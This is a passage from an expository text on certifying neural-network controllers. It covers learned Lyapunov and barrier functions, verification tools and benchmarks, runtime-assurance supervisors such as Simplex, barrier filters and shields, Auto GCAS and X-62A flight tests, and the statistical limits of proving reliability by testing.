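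In two or more dimensions, $V$ may fall at a state whose successor lies outside the region the verifier searched. The certified region of attraction is therefore only the largest level set of $V$ (the states with $V$ below some constant) that fits inside that region.

The same loop can train a barrier function. If the safety requirement is $|x| \le 4$, the network

$$B(x) = 4 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

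is negative in every forbidden state and zero or more elsewhere. The verifier must also prove that whenever $B$ is at least zero, it is still at least zero one step later. Under the finished policy this is true, since no state within the limit moves beyond 3.8. Usually $B$ must exclude some permitted states too, as the barrier for the braking car excludes those from which a crash is already certain.

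### Faster ways to search for violations

Chang and co-authors searched with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any numbers satisfy a set of formulas. On plants with up to six state variables, they reported much larger regions of attraction than linear-quadratic regulators achieved. SMT solvers can handle almost any equations but are slow. Li and colleagues explain that this is partly because the solvers make little use of graphics processors.

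Dai and co-authors used integer programming in *Lyapunov-Stable Neural-Network Control* (2021). Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive becomes a binary variable, and an optimiser searches for the state that most violates the Lyapunov condition. This requires piecewise-linear dynamics, so they first trained a network to approximate the plant. Their largest example was a simulated 3D quadrotor with twelve state variables.

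*Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang et al., 2024) removes the slow solver from training. A fast gradient search finds counterexamples during training, and α,β-CROWN attempts the proof only at the end. The paper also certifies output-feedback controllers, which receive sensor readings rather than the full state. In that case a second network estimates the state, and $V$ must also cover the estimation error, which can double the number of variables. A proof is useful here because, as Doyle's counterexample shows, a good controller and a good estimator can have almost no stability margin when combined.

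### Training on boxes

A counterexample is a single state, and correcting the policy there may leave a violation at a nearby state. Certified training instead penalises an upper bound on the change in $V$ over a whole box of states. Because the bound is differentiable in the weights, gradient descent can reduce it.

On the box from $x = 1$ to $x = 2$, the finished policy gives a next state between 0.2 and 1.4. By interval arithmetic, the new $V$ is at most 1.96 and the old $V$ is at least 1, so the upper bound on the change is $+0.96$. This bound does not prove that $V$ decreases, although $V$ actually falls by at least 0.96 throughout the box. Splitting the box at 1.5 gives tighter bounds. On the lower half, the new $V$ is at most 0.64 and the old $V$ is at least 1. On the upper half, the new $V$ is at most 1.96 and the old $V$ is at least 2.25. Both bounds on the change are now negative,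 which proves that $V$ decreases throughout the box.

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li, Hsieh and Zhang do this splitting during training, dividing the boxes with the worst bounds. In a 2024 version of the work, they verified a quadrotor controller more than five times faster than the earlier method, with a region of attraction 16 times as large.

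Another line of work aims at larger regions. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov described the region of attraction exactly with a function that is 0 at the target and rises to 1 at the region's edge. For the one-state plant, the edge is at $\pm 5$. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (2025), Haoyu Li and co-authors train an approximation of Zubov's function and use it to choose new samples, so that the training region grows with the region of attraction. They report regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of earlier ones. In six dimensions, 150,000 times the volume corresponds to about seven times the width.

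### Structured functions

A Lyapunov function must be positive away from the target as well as fall along trajectories. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, guarantee the first condition by the network's structure. Their best design, a Polyak–Łojasiewicz network, computes

$$V(x) = \tfrac12\,\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2,$$

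where $G$ is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $\nu$. Since $\mu$ is positive, $V$ can be zero only at the target, and the verifier has just the decrease to check.

Training both networks from random weights often fails, so the training has three phases. The controller first learns to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, then $V$ learns to fit that controller, and finally the two train together with the verifier in the loop. After a successful proof, the program tries to extend it outwards, ring by ring, without further training.

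The tests covered two plants with two state variables each, using controllers with 177 parameters. On an inverted pendulum, the average certified area after expansion was 821 for the structured network and 324 for a plain quadratic $V$, and the whole process took about four minutes. On a path-following vehicle, the quadratic did better, with 56 against 24 for the structured network, so a neural Lyapunov function does not always certify a larger area. The pendulum is also easy to control, because its motor can deliver 6 newton metres of torque, while gravity exerts at most 0.74, calculated from the published mass and length.

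### Hyperlyve

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its program lists every region of states on which $V$ is linear, then checks the regions in parallel. To confirm that $V$ is positive on a region, the program checks only the corners. The slope of $V$ is constant within each region, so the equations of motion are the only nonlinear part left to bound when checking that $V$ decreases along the motion. If $V = |x|$, for example, the program checks that the state moves toward the target from either side.

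The same work proves that checking either condition is co-NP-complete. One state where a condition fails is enough to disprove it, and anyone can test that state quickly, but there may be no short proof that a condition holds. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can check either condition quickly for every network. Just listing the regions can take exponential time.

Hyperlyve's 150-fold speed-up applies only to this listing of regions. On an ACAS Xu network, it found all 39,835 regions in 8 seconds, while a tool called Relucent took 1,212 seconds. A third tool, RPM, took 350 seconds, about 44 times as long as Hyperlyve. On some small networks, Hyperlyve was slightly slower than one of the other tools. Only Hyperlyve finished the largest network, which has 6.4 million regions, and it took under 16 minutes.

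The next table shows the time Yarbrough and colleagues measured for training a Lyapunov function and proving it valid. Fossil and LyZNet both rely on an SMT solver.

| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Zubov-based method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
| Lorenz system, no controller | 3 | Over 1 h | 251 s | 425 s | 43 s |
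| Two-link robot arm with neural controller | 4 | Over 1 h | Over 1 h | Failed | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model, no controller | 10 | Over 1 h | Not run | Not run | 77 s |

Hyperlyve does not train controllers. The pendulum and arm controllers were finished before it started, and the ten-variable system has no controller. The comparison with LyZNet and the Zubov-based method is also uneven, because they certify a region of attraction, while Hyperlyve checks that $V$ falls throughout a given box. Yarbrough and colleagues describe the box as certified, but trajectories can leave it. One of their test systems is $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_2$, with both variables between $-10$ and 10. At the state (9, 9), $x_1$ grows at a rate of 72 and leaves the box almost at once. The region of attraction guaranteed by the proof is again the largest level set of $V$ inside the box.

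Hyperlyve may be most useful as the verifier in a training loop. On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each stopped at the first counterexample, after about two seconds. Hyperlyve took about as long to find its first, but within 12 seconds it had found one in each of 221 faulty regions, which gives the learner many more counterexamples to train on.

### The LSNC-ReLU and cersyve benchmarks

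The 2026 verification competition included two sets of such certificates. One of them, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. In each of its 80 instances, a tool must prove or refute that the Lyapunov condition holds on a randomly chosen ring between two level sets. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any instance. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and produced its networks by certified training, so the networks may suit tools based on bound propagation.

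Cersyve tests safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, and requires a proof over the whole bounded state space. Each task comes with a certificate from ordinary pre-training and a fine-tuned version of it. In the 12 scored instances, six certificates held and six failed, as would be expected if fine-tuning repaired the pre-trained certificates. Three tools solved all 12 instances. SuperSimple, the baseline without branching, found the six counterexamples but could not prove any of the six certificates that held.

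### Random disturbances

If gusts or sensor noise have no firm limit, no certificate can guarantee that $V$ falls at every step, but $V$ may still fall on average. Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger train networks to fall on average in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2022). A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never more than its current value.

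Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the one-state plant raises the expected next value of $V = x^2$ by 0.01, but that value is still below the present one whenever $|x|$ is between about 0.11 and 4.99. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 reaches 24.9 with a probability of at most 1/24.9. This shows, without simulation, that from $x = 1$ the chance of reaching 4.99 before coming within 0.11 of the target is at most 4%, though the true chance is far smaller.

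### Controllers that are stable whatever their weights

All these methods need a verifier, which may not finish in the time available. An older approach restricts the controller's form so that training cannot produce an unstable controller. It goes back to the neural adaptive control of the 1990s. In Sanner and Slotine's *Gaussian Networks for Direct Adaptive Control* (1992), for example, the network kept learning during operation, using an update rule derived from a Lyapunov function.

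The idea fits in one dimension. Let the plant be $\dot x = w\varphi(x) + u$, where $\varphi$ is the output of a network unit and $w$ is an unknown weight. The controller uses an estimate $\hat w$ to cancel the unknown term, with $u = -kx - \hat w\varphi(x)$. Take

$$V = \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}(\hat w - w)^2.$$

If the estimate changes at the rate $\dot{\hat w} = \gamma x\varphi(x)$, the terms containing the unknown $w$ cancel and $\dot V = -kx^2$. The state therefore approaches zero even if $\hat w$ never reaches $w$. In practice a network matches the plant only approximately and over a limited range, so the usual result is that the error stays small.

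Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced recurrent equilibrium networks in 2021 with the same aim, but for networks that engineers train before use. Such a network has a memory, and its units may depend on one another within a single step, so computing an output requires solving for a consistent set of values. A formula converts any choice of parameters into weights that make the network stable. In the simplest case, the memory follows $m^+ = am + y$, where $y$ is the measurement and $a = \tanh\theta$. Whatever value training gives $\theta$, $a$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, so the memory fades.

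A stable controller can still destabilise the plant it controls. The Youla parameterisation, from the 1970s, deals with this for linear plants. The engineer starts with a simple stabilising law and adds the output of any stable system $Q$, which sees only the difference between the measured state and the state that the model predicted. Take the one-state plant with a disturbance $w$ and no limit on the command, and let $u = -x + q$. The model predicts $1.2x + u$, so the difference is exactly $w$, and

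$$x^+ = 0.2x + q + w.$$

Since $q$ depends only on past disturbances, $Q$ adds no feedback loop through $x$, so no stable $Q$ can cause instability. Conversely, every stabilising controller of a linear plant has this form. Wang, Barbara, Revay and Manchester (2022) use a recurrent equilibrium network as $Q$, so that training searches only among stabilising controllers.

This guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the state actually grows by 30% per step, the difference also contains a tenth of the previous state, so the output of $Q$ affects its own later input. A $Q$ that multiplies the difference by 8 then makes the system unstable, although it would be stable with an exact model. The guarantee also assumes unlimited commands. If commands must stay between $-1$ and 1, no controller can bring the state back from beyond 5.

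For plants with such limits, engineers can fall back on a proof after training. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification…*, describe the controller by polynomial equations and inequalities. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y - z \ge 0, \qquad y(y - z) = 0,$$

and no other $y$ does, so the description is exact. A convex optimisation program then searches for a Lyapunov function. Detailleur and colleagues extend the method to recurrent equilibrium networks. One of their examples is a ReLU network with two layers of five units, trained on 62,500 commands from a predictive controller, for a plant that no controller can bring back once its second state variable reaches 2. The certified region is smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller can plan, but it includes some states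 outside that set. The optimisation grows quickly with the size of the network, and both of their examples have two state variables.

### Objections and replies

Almost every system in this section has between two and twelve state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a faster branch-and-bound verifier for graphics processors and tests it on six systems, but notes that the computation required still grows rapidly with dimension and may eventually make the method impractical. One defense of these methods is that many control loops are small. Cruise control needs little more than a distance and two speeds, and engineers already divide the control of large machines into loops of this size.

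Most of the proofs also assume that the equations of motion are known, and on LSNC-ReLU the "quadrotor" is a small network that approximates one. Researchers have begun to relax this assumption. The Lipschitz-network method allows a disturbance whose limit depends on the state. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* starts from recorded data and uses an SMT solver to confirm that the Lyapunov conditions hold for a levitating iron ball with three state variables. Both methods still assume a limit on the error, which someone has to justify.

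Certified regions are often smaller than the regions where the controller actually works. For the iron ball, $V$ falls over a wider set of states than the guarantee covers, which suggests that the controller works far outside its certified region. The smaller region makes the certificate less useful but does not make the controller less safe. Ring-by-ring expansion and Zubov-based training both recover part of the missing region.

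The loss in performance from requiring a certificate is harder to judge. The training penalty favours controllers that make $V$ fall, so choosing $V = x^2$ rules out any manoeuvre that first takes the state further from its target, such as driving past a parking space before reversing into it. A learned $V$ can take a shape that permits the manoeuvre, and Dai and co-authors report that their certified controllers outperformed a linear-quadratic regulator. However, a linear controller is a weak baseline on a nonlinear plant, and a network of the same size trained for performance alone would be a fairer comparison. Ledesma Martin and Pauli measure the area of the certified region, the running time and the success rate, but not how quickly or efficiently their controllers reach the target, so their experiments don't show how much performance is lost.

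## Supervising an unproven controller with a proven one

Some engineers avoid the restrictions of certified training by leaving the network as it is. They put a small trusted component between the network and the machine it controls, and let the component replace any dangerous command. If the component always acts in time, the machine is safe whatever the network does, so only the component needs a proof.

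For the braking car, supervision differs only slightly from the earlier methods. Teuber and colleagues would prove that the network's command satisfies an inequality in every state of the invariant set. A computer in the car can instead check the same inequality for each command as it arrives, in the current state only, and brake fully if the check fails.

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the supervisor's proof gets no harder as the network grows and remains valid when engineers retrain or replace the network. But a supervisor also adds cost and more parts that can fail, so they advise against using one where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They also expect engineers to have some confidence in the main controller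 already.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known design in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast program with a timer and allow it only to rearrange the items, not to add, change or delete any. A single pass through the result then checks that it is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

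It may be impossible to tell whether a control command is correct, so Sha's design, Simplex, checks the command's consequences. A monitor predicts the next state and tests whether a simple, proven backup controller could still recover from it. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, a switch gives control to the backup.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller, starting there, keeps every later state recoverable too. For the car, with full braking as the backup, these states form the invariant set $d \ge v^2/12$. The monitor must switch to the backup before the car leaves this set. If the network commands the car to coast at 20 m/s for the next 0.1 seconds, the car will travel 2 metres and then need 33.3 metres to stop, so the monitor must reject the command at any distance below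 35.3 metres. If the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the limit is 36 metres. A simpler monitor checks only the present state and shrinks the recoverable set by the most that the state can change in one time step.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. According to Sha, its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

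Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. If it returns as soon as the state is safe, control may switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out actuators and disturbs passengers. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) return control to a neural controller after an intervention and retrain it to propose fewer unsafe actions. They tested this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

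The backup controller does not always need a proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) treats it as a source of proposals. The system accepts a new command only if it comes with a complete backup plan that passes a safety check, and otherwise follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks control groups of simulated F-16s, which avoid collisions even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands. The program that checks the plans must still be trusted, and it needs a correct model of the aircraft.

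### Control barrier functions

Simplex either passes a command unchanged or replaces it completely, so in the car every intervention is an emergency stop. A filter based on a control barrier function changes the command only as much as necessary.

In this section, let $u$ be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Let

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

be the car's barrier function, as before, with $b = 6$ m/s². It is the distance that would remain in front of the car after full braking. Since $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = u$, the rate of change of $h$ is

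$$\dot h = -v - \frac{vu}{b}.$$

The filter requires $\dot h \ge -h$. The margin $h$ may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. Solving for the command gives

$$u \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 40 metres and 20 m/s, $h$ is 6.7 metres, and the filter requires braking of at least 4 m/s². At 60 metres and the same speed, $h$ is 26.7 metres, and the filter allows acceleration up to 2 m/s².

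At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the $u$ closest to the network's command that satisfies this inequality and the limits of the brakes and engine. In this example, the answer is the smaller of the network's command and the bound. If the network's command is to coast towards the obstacle at 20 m/s, the filter starts to brake gently at 53.3 metres, whereas the Simplex switch starts to brake fully at 35.3 metres.

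Engineers can adjust how early the filter acts by replacing $-h$ with $-\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is any increasing function that is zero at zero. With $\dot h \ge -3h$, the filter would still let the car coast at 40 metres, but it would have to brake harder later.

The same method works for plants with many state variables and commands if the equations of motion are linear in the command. The condition on $\dot h$ is then also linear in the command, and finding the closest permitted command is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) develops this approach.

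The Robotarium is a laboratory where outside researchers run their own code on a swarm of small robots over the internet. Its operators cannot verify every program they receive, so they use a barrier filter that adjusts the robots' commands to prevent collisions, as Hobbs and colleagues describe. A suitable $h$ is easy to find for these robots because their motion model is very simple, but finding one is hard for most nonlinear plants.

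### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function directly from the model. Let $\ell(x)$ measure how far state $x$ is from failure, with zero or less meaning that the plant has failed. The value function $V(x)$ is the smallest value $\ell$ takes from state $x$ onwards under the best possible commands. If $V(x)$ is positive, some sequence of commands prevents failure; otherwise failure is unavoidable.

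For the car, $\ell$ is the distance $d$, and the best command is full braking. The car is then closest to the obstacle when it stops, so the value function is $d - v^2/12$, the same as $h$.

For other plants, a program can compute $V$ on a grid of states. It starts with $V_0 = \ell$ and repeats

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_u\, \min_w\, V_k\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}$$

until the values stop changing. The minimum over $w$ treats the disturbance as an opponent that always makes the worst choice. Apart from grid errors, the result is the largest set of states that any controller could keep safe under the modelled disturbances.

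The simplest filter based on $V$ passes the network's commands through unchanged until $V$ is close to zero, then applies the command that steers the state towards higher values of $V$. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) also describes a gentler version that allows $V$ to fall while it is large, as a barrier filter does.

The computation needed for the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at about five or six variables and reports that even small problems take seconds to minutes, which is too slow for a robot that discovers new obstacles as it moves. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor inside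 the robot's control loop. For larger systems, researchers train a network to approximate $V$. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on one such method, DeepReach. The approximation may give a positive value to a state from which a crash is certain, so it needs an error bound before anyone can rely on it.

### Predictive safety filters and shields

A predictive safety filter does not compute a large safe set in advance. It borrows the planning method of predictive control, but with a different goal. Given the network's command $u_{\text{des}}$, it solves

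$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{des}}\|^2$$

subject to the same constraints as in predictive control, including a small final set in which a backup law can keep the plant safe. If a safe plan can begin with the network's command, the filter passes that command unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that leaves a safe plan available. Recursive feasibility carries over from predictive control, so with an exact model the filter never runs out of options.

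Engineers can make the final set larger, which takes more analysis beforehand, or plan further ahead, which takes more computation during operation. A longer plan also gives errors in the model more time to build up.

A shield is the equivalent for systems with a finite number of states and actions. Suppose a car moves in whole cells, with a top speed of 3 cells per step. At each step it changes its speed by at most one, then advances by the new speed. A program lists all states and repeatedly deletes those in which every action leads to a crash or to a state it has already deleted. On the first pass it deletes speed 3 with fewer than two free cells ahead, because even a braking car advances two cells. It also deletes speed 2 with no free cells. On the second pass it deletes speed 3 with exactly two free cells, because braking leads to speed 2 with none. On the third pass it finds nothing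 more to delete.

The shield permits only actions that lead to the remaining states. At speed 3, the car has to brake if it has five free cells but may keep its speed if it has six. In reinforcement learning, a shield can also prevent crashes during training. A penalty for crashes in the reward function does not guarantee this.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the first three methods in the table. It also describes model predictive shielding, which simulates a fixed backup policy from the next state instead of searching for a plan.

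| Method | Work before operation | Work at each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Find a function $h$ whose safe set some available command can always maintain | Solve a small optimisation problem | Finding $h$ for nonlinear plants; it may cover only some of the safe states |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Compute $V$ on a grid | Look up $V$ | Cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
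| Predictive safety filter | Find a small final set and a backup law | Plan many steps ahead | Heavy computation, especially for nonlinear plants |
| Shield | Delete unsafe states from a finite model | Look up the permitted actions | Describing the plant with a finite model |

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the best-documented runtime assurance system in service, supervises human pilots. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in late 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

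In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so the current total may be higher. Lockheed Martin reports that more than 600 F-16s carry the system, and the F-35 has had it since 2019. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) says the F-16 version was still being expanded and upgraded in May 2026.

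Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Before the system entered service, the test team flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots do so. The designers therefore needed to know how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds left.

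Auto GCAS shows that a simple supervisor can protect an aircraft from a controller that nobody could verify, the human pilot. It is weaker evidence that the same approach works for neural networks, because pilots rarely fly towards the ground, while a badly trained network might trigger the supervisor constantly.

### The X-62A

Engineers have tested learned controllers under a supervisor on the X-62A, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's modified F-16. The Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA first let machine-learning agents fly it in late 2022. According to the aviation outlet The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot.

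The engineers left these trips unchanged and rewrote the rest, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. In 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but said that every flight was rated low risk, no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

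The programme is still running. In February 2026, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* reported on flights in which an agent tried to evade missiles, with test pilots on board to disengage it. In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel campaign that tested new safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the operator.

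A human pilot is still the final safeguard on the X-62A. The flights show that a supervisor lets engineers test unproven networks on a real fighter. An uncrewed aircraft would also need an automatic backup that could fly it home.

### A standard practice, and cars with two driving stacks

The standards body ASTM International has turned the Simplex design into a standard practice, F3269. The first edition, from 2017, concerns unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally and, according to Hobbs and colleagues, allows filters other than Simplex. The practice gives developers a common architecture, but a regulator still has to decide whether to accept a particular aircraft.

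F3269 allows several backup functions, such as one to avoid the ground, another to avoid other aircraft and a third to stay out of forbidden airspace. These may conflict, for example when an aircraft climbs to miss a hill and enters forbidden airspace. One NASA-led design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft may then break a less important limit. The alternative is a single supervisor that handles every danger together and can look for a manoeuvre that avoids them all. It can find better solutions, but costs more and takes longer to develop.

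Some car makers also pair a learned driving system with a conventional one. In January 2026 the chip company Nvidia described such a system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A large network normally drives while a conventional software stack runs alongside it, and an evaluator switches control to the conventional stack when it assesses the network as unreliable in the current situation.

This resembles Simplex, but a traditional driving stack is not simple, because it has to recognise other road users, usually with trained networks of its own, and plan a route through traffic. According to Foo's summary of *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha's 2001 paper showed that dividing development effort between two different versions can lower reliability as well as raise it. The gain comes from having a simple and reliable core. The rule for switching controllers also matters, because an estimate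 of the network's reliability does not establish that the car can still recover. A rule such as Mobileye's RSS would provide a firmer test, since the supervisor would check each command against the minimum distances and brake when the command broke them. The guarantee would depend on the braking values assumed in RSS.

### What a supervisor still needs

A supervisor depends on its own model and sensors, and either can be wrong. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*), so it cannot avoid a mast that is missing from the database. If its navigation unit is faulty, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added monitors that disable automatic recovery when a supporting system fails. The monitors prevent the supervisor from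 causing a crash, but they also leave the pilot without its protection.

Engineers can allow for smaller errors with a margin. If the car's distance reading may be up to 2 metres too long, the filter can use $h = d - 2 - v^2/12$. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, it then requires braking of 4.6 m/s² instead of 4. Robust barrier functions extend this approach to disturbances in the plant's motion. Someone still has to justify the 2-metre bound, which is particularly difficult if the distance comes from a camera and a trained network.

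A badly chosen barrier may also require a command that the actuators cannot deliver. Suppose engineers use the familiar rule of staying at least 1.5 seconds from the obstacle, so that $h = d - 1.5v$. The condition $\dot h \ge -h$ becomes $u \le (h - v)/1.5$. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, $h$ is zero, and the filter requires braking of 13.3 m/s², more than twice what the brakes can deliver. The optimisation has no solution because the rule classifies this state as safe even though the car cannot stop before the obstacle.

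Engineers must therefore prove that, in every state in the safe set, some available command satisfies the condition. For $h = d - v^2/12$, full braking always satisfies it. If there are several barriers, proving this for each one separately is not enough. A car with an obstacle ahead and a lorry close behind may be able to satisfy either condition but not both. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) proposes barriers that adjust when the limits on the command change, and applies them to cruise control.

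A gust or a modelling error can push the plant outside the safe set, where an ordinary filter may have no valid command. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) describes a filter that returns the plant to the safe set from a larger region around it.

A digital filter updates its command only at intervals, and the barrier condition above holds only at the instant when the filter computes the command. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, the filter allowed the car to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the car held that command for a full second, it would be travelling at 22 m/s and need 40.3 metres to stop, with only 39 metres left before the obstacle. Requiring $h$ to be nonnegative at the next sample prevents this by limiting the acceleration to 1.68 m/s². With samples every 0.1 seconds, the correction is much smaller.

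Safety filters can also be too cautious. If a network keeps trying to drive past a parked van that blocks its lane, the barrier filter slows the car until it is barely moving, and the car never gets past. The filter makes the smallest possible correction to the next command and does not plan a path around the van. The car therefore lacks liveness, the property that a system eventually does what it should. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) makes liveness a second requirement for the filter. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the network on the situations in which the supervisor intervened, so that it learns to avoid them.

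All these methods also depend on a state, or a repeating motion, in which the plant can safely remain. Cars and helicopters can come to rest. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot, but it can circle until its fuel runs low. At 100 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle is about 3.5 kilometres across, and that airspace must be clear. A walking robot that freezes mid-step falls over, so its backup has to finish the step and bring the robot to a stable stance, which takes time and firm ground. Hobbs and colleagues list several filters for walking robots and exoskeletons, so the problem is solvable. Even for a car, stopping is safe only if the surroundings permit it. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway can satisfy its barrier function and still be hit from behind.

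## Measuring reliability instead of proving it

Every method described so far depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings, and a supervisor with a wrong model can fail along with the network. Some engineers would therefore judge a complex learned system by its results, as regulators judge a medicine. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades while pharmacologists still argue about how it relieves pain, because trials and long use have measured its benefits and harms. Trials of a controller also need no equations, because wet roads, worn brakes, rounding errors and other problems affect how often it fails even if no engineer anticipated them. People already accept human drivers and pilots on their record, without proofs.

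### What a run of successes can show

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of trials, and no trial affects another, its chance of passing $n$ trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. For 50 successes in 50 trials, the bound is 5.8%. A robot arm that drops one cup in 17 would still get through 50 trials without a drop about one time in twenty. If an arm drops one cup in the 50 trials, the bound rises to 9.1%.

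Testing can easily miss rare faults. Suppose the braking policy with the hidden spike at 19.2 m/s fails on one approach in 10,000. Engineers who run 3,000 test drives have a 74% chance of seeing no failures. They would need about 30,000 drives for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a target used in aviation, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, works through a stricter case, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

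Even if developers fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, testing can take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

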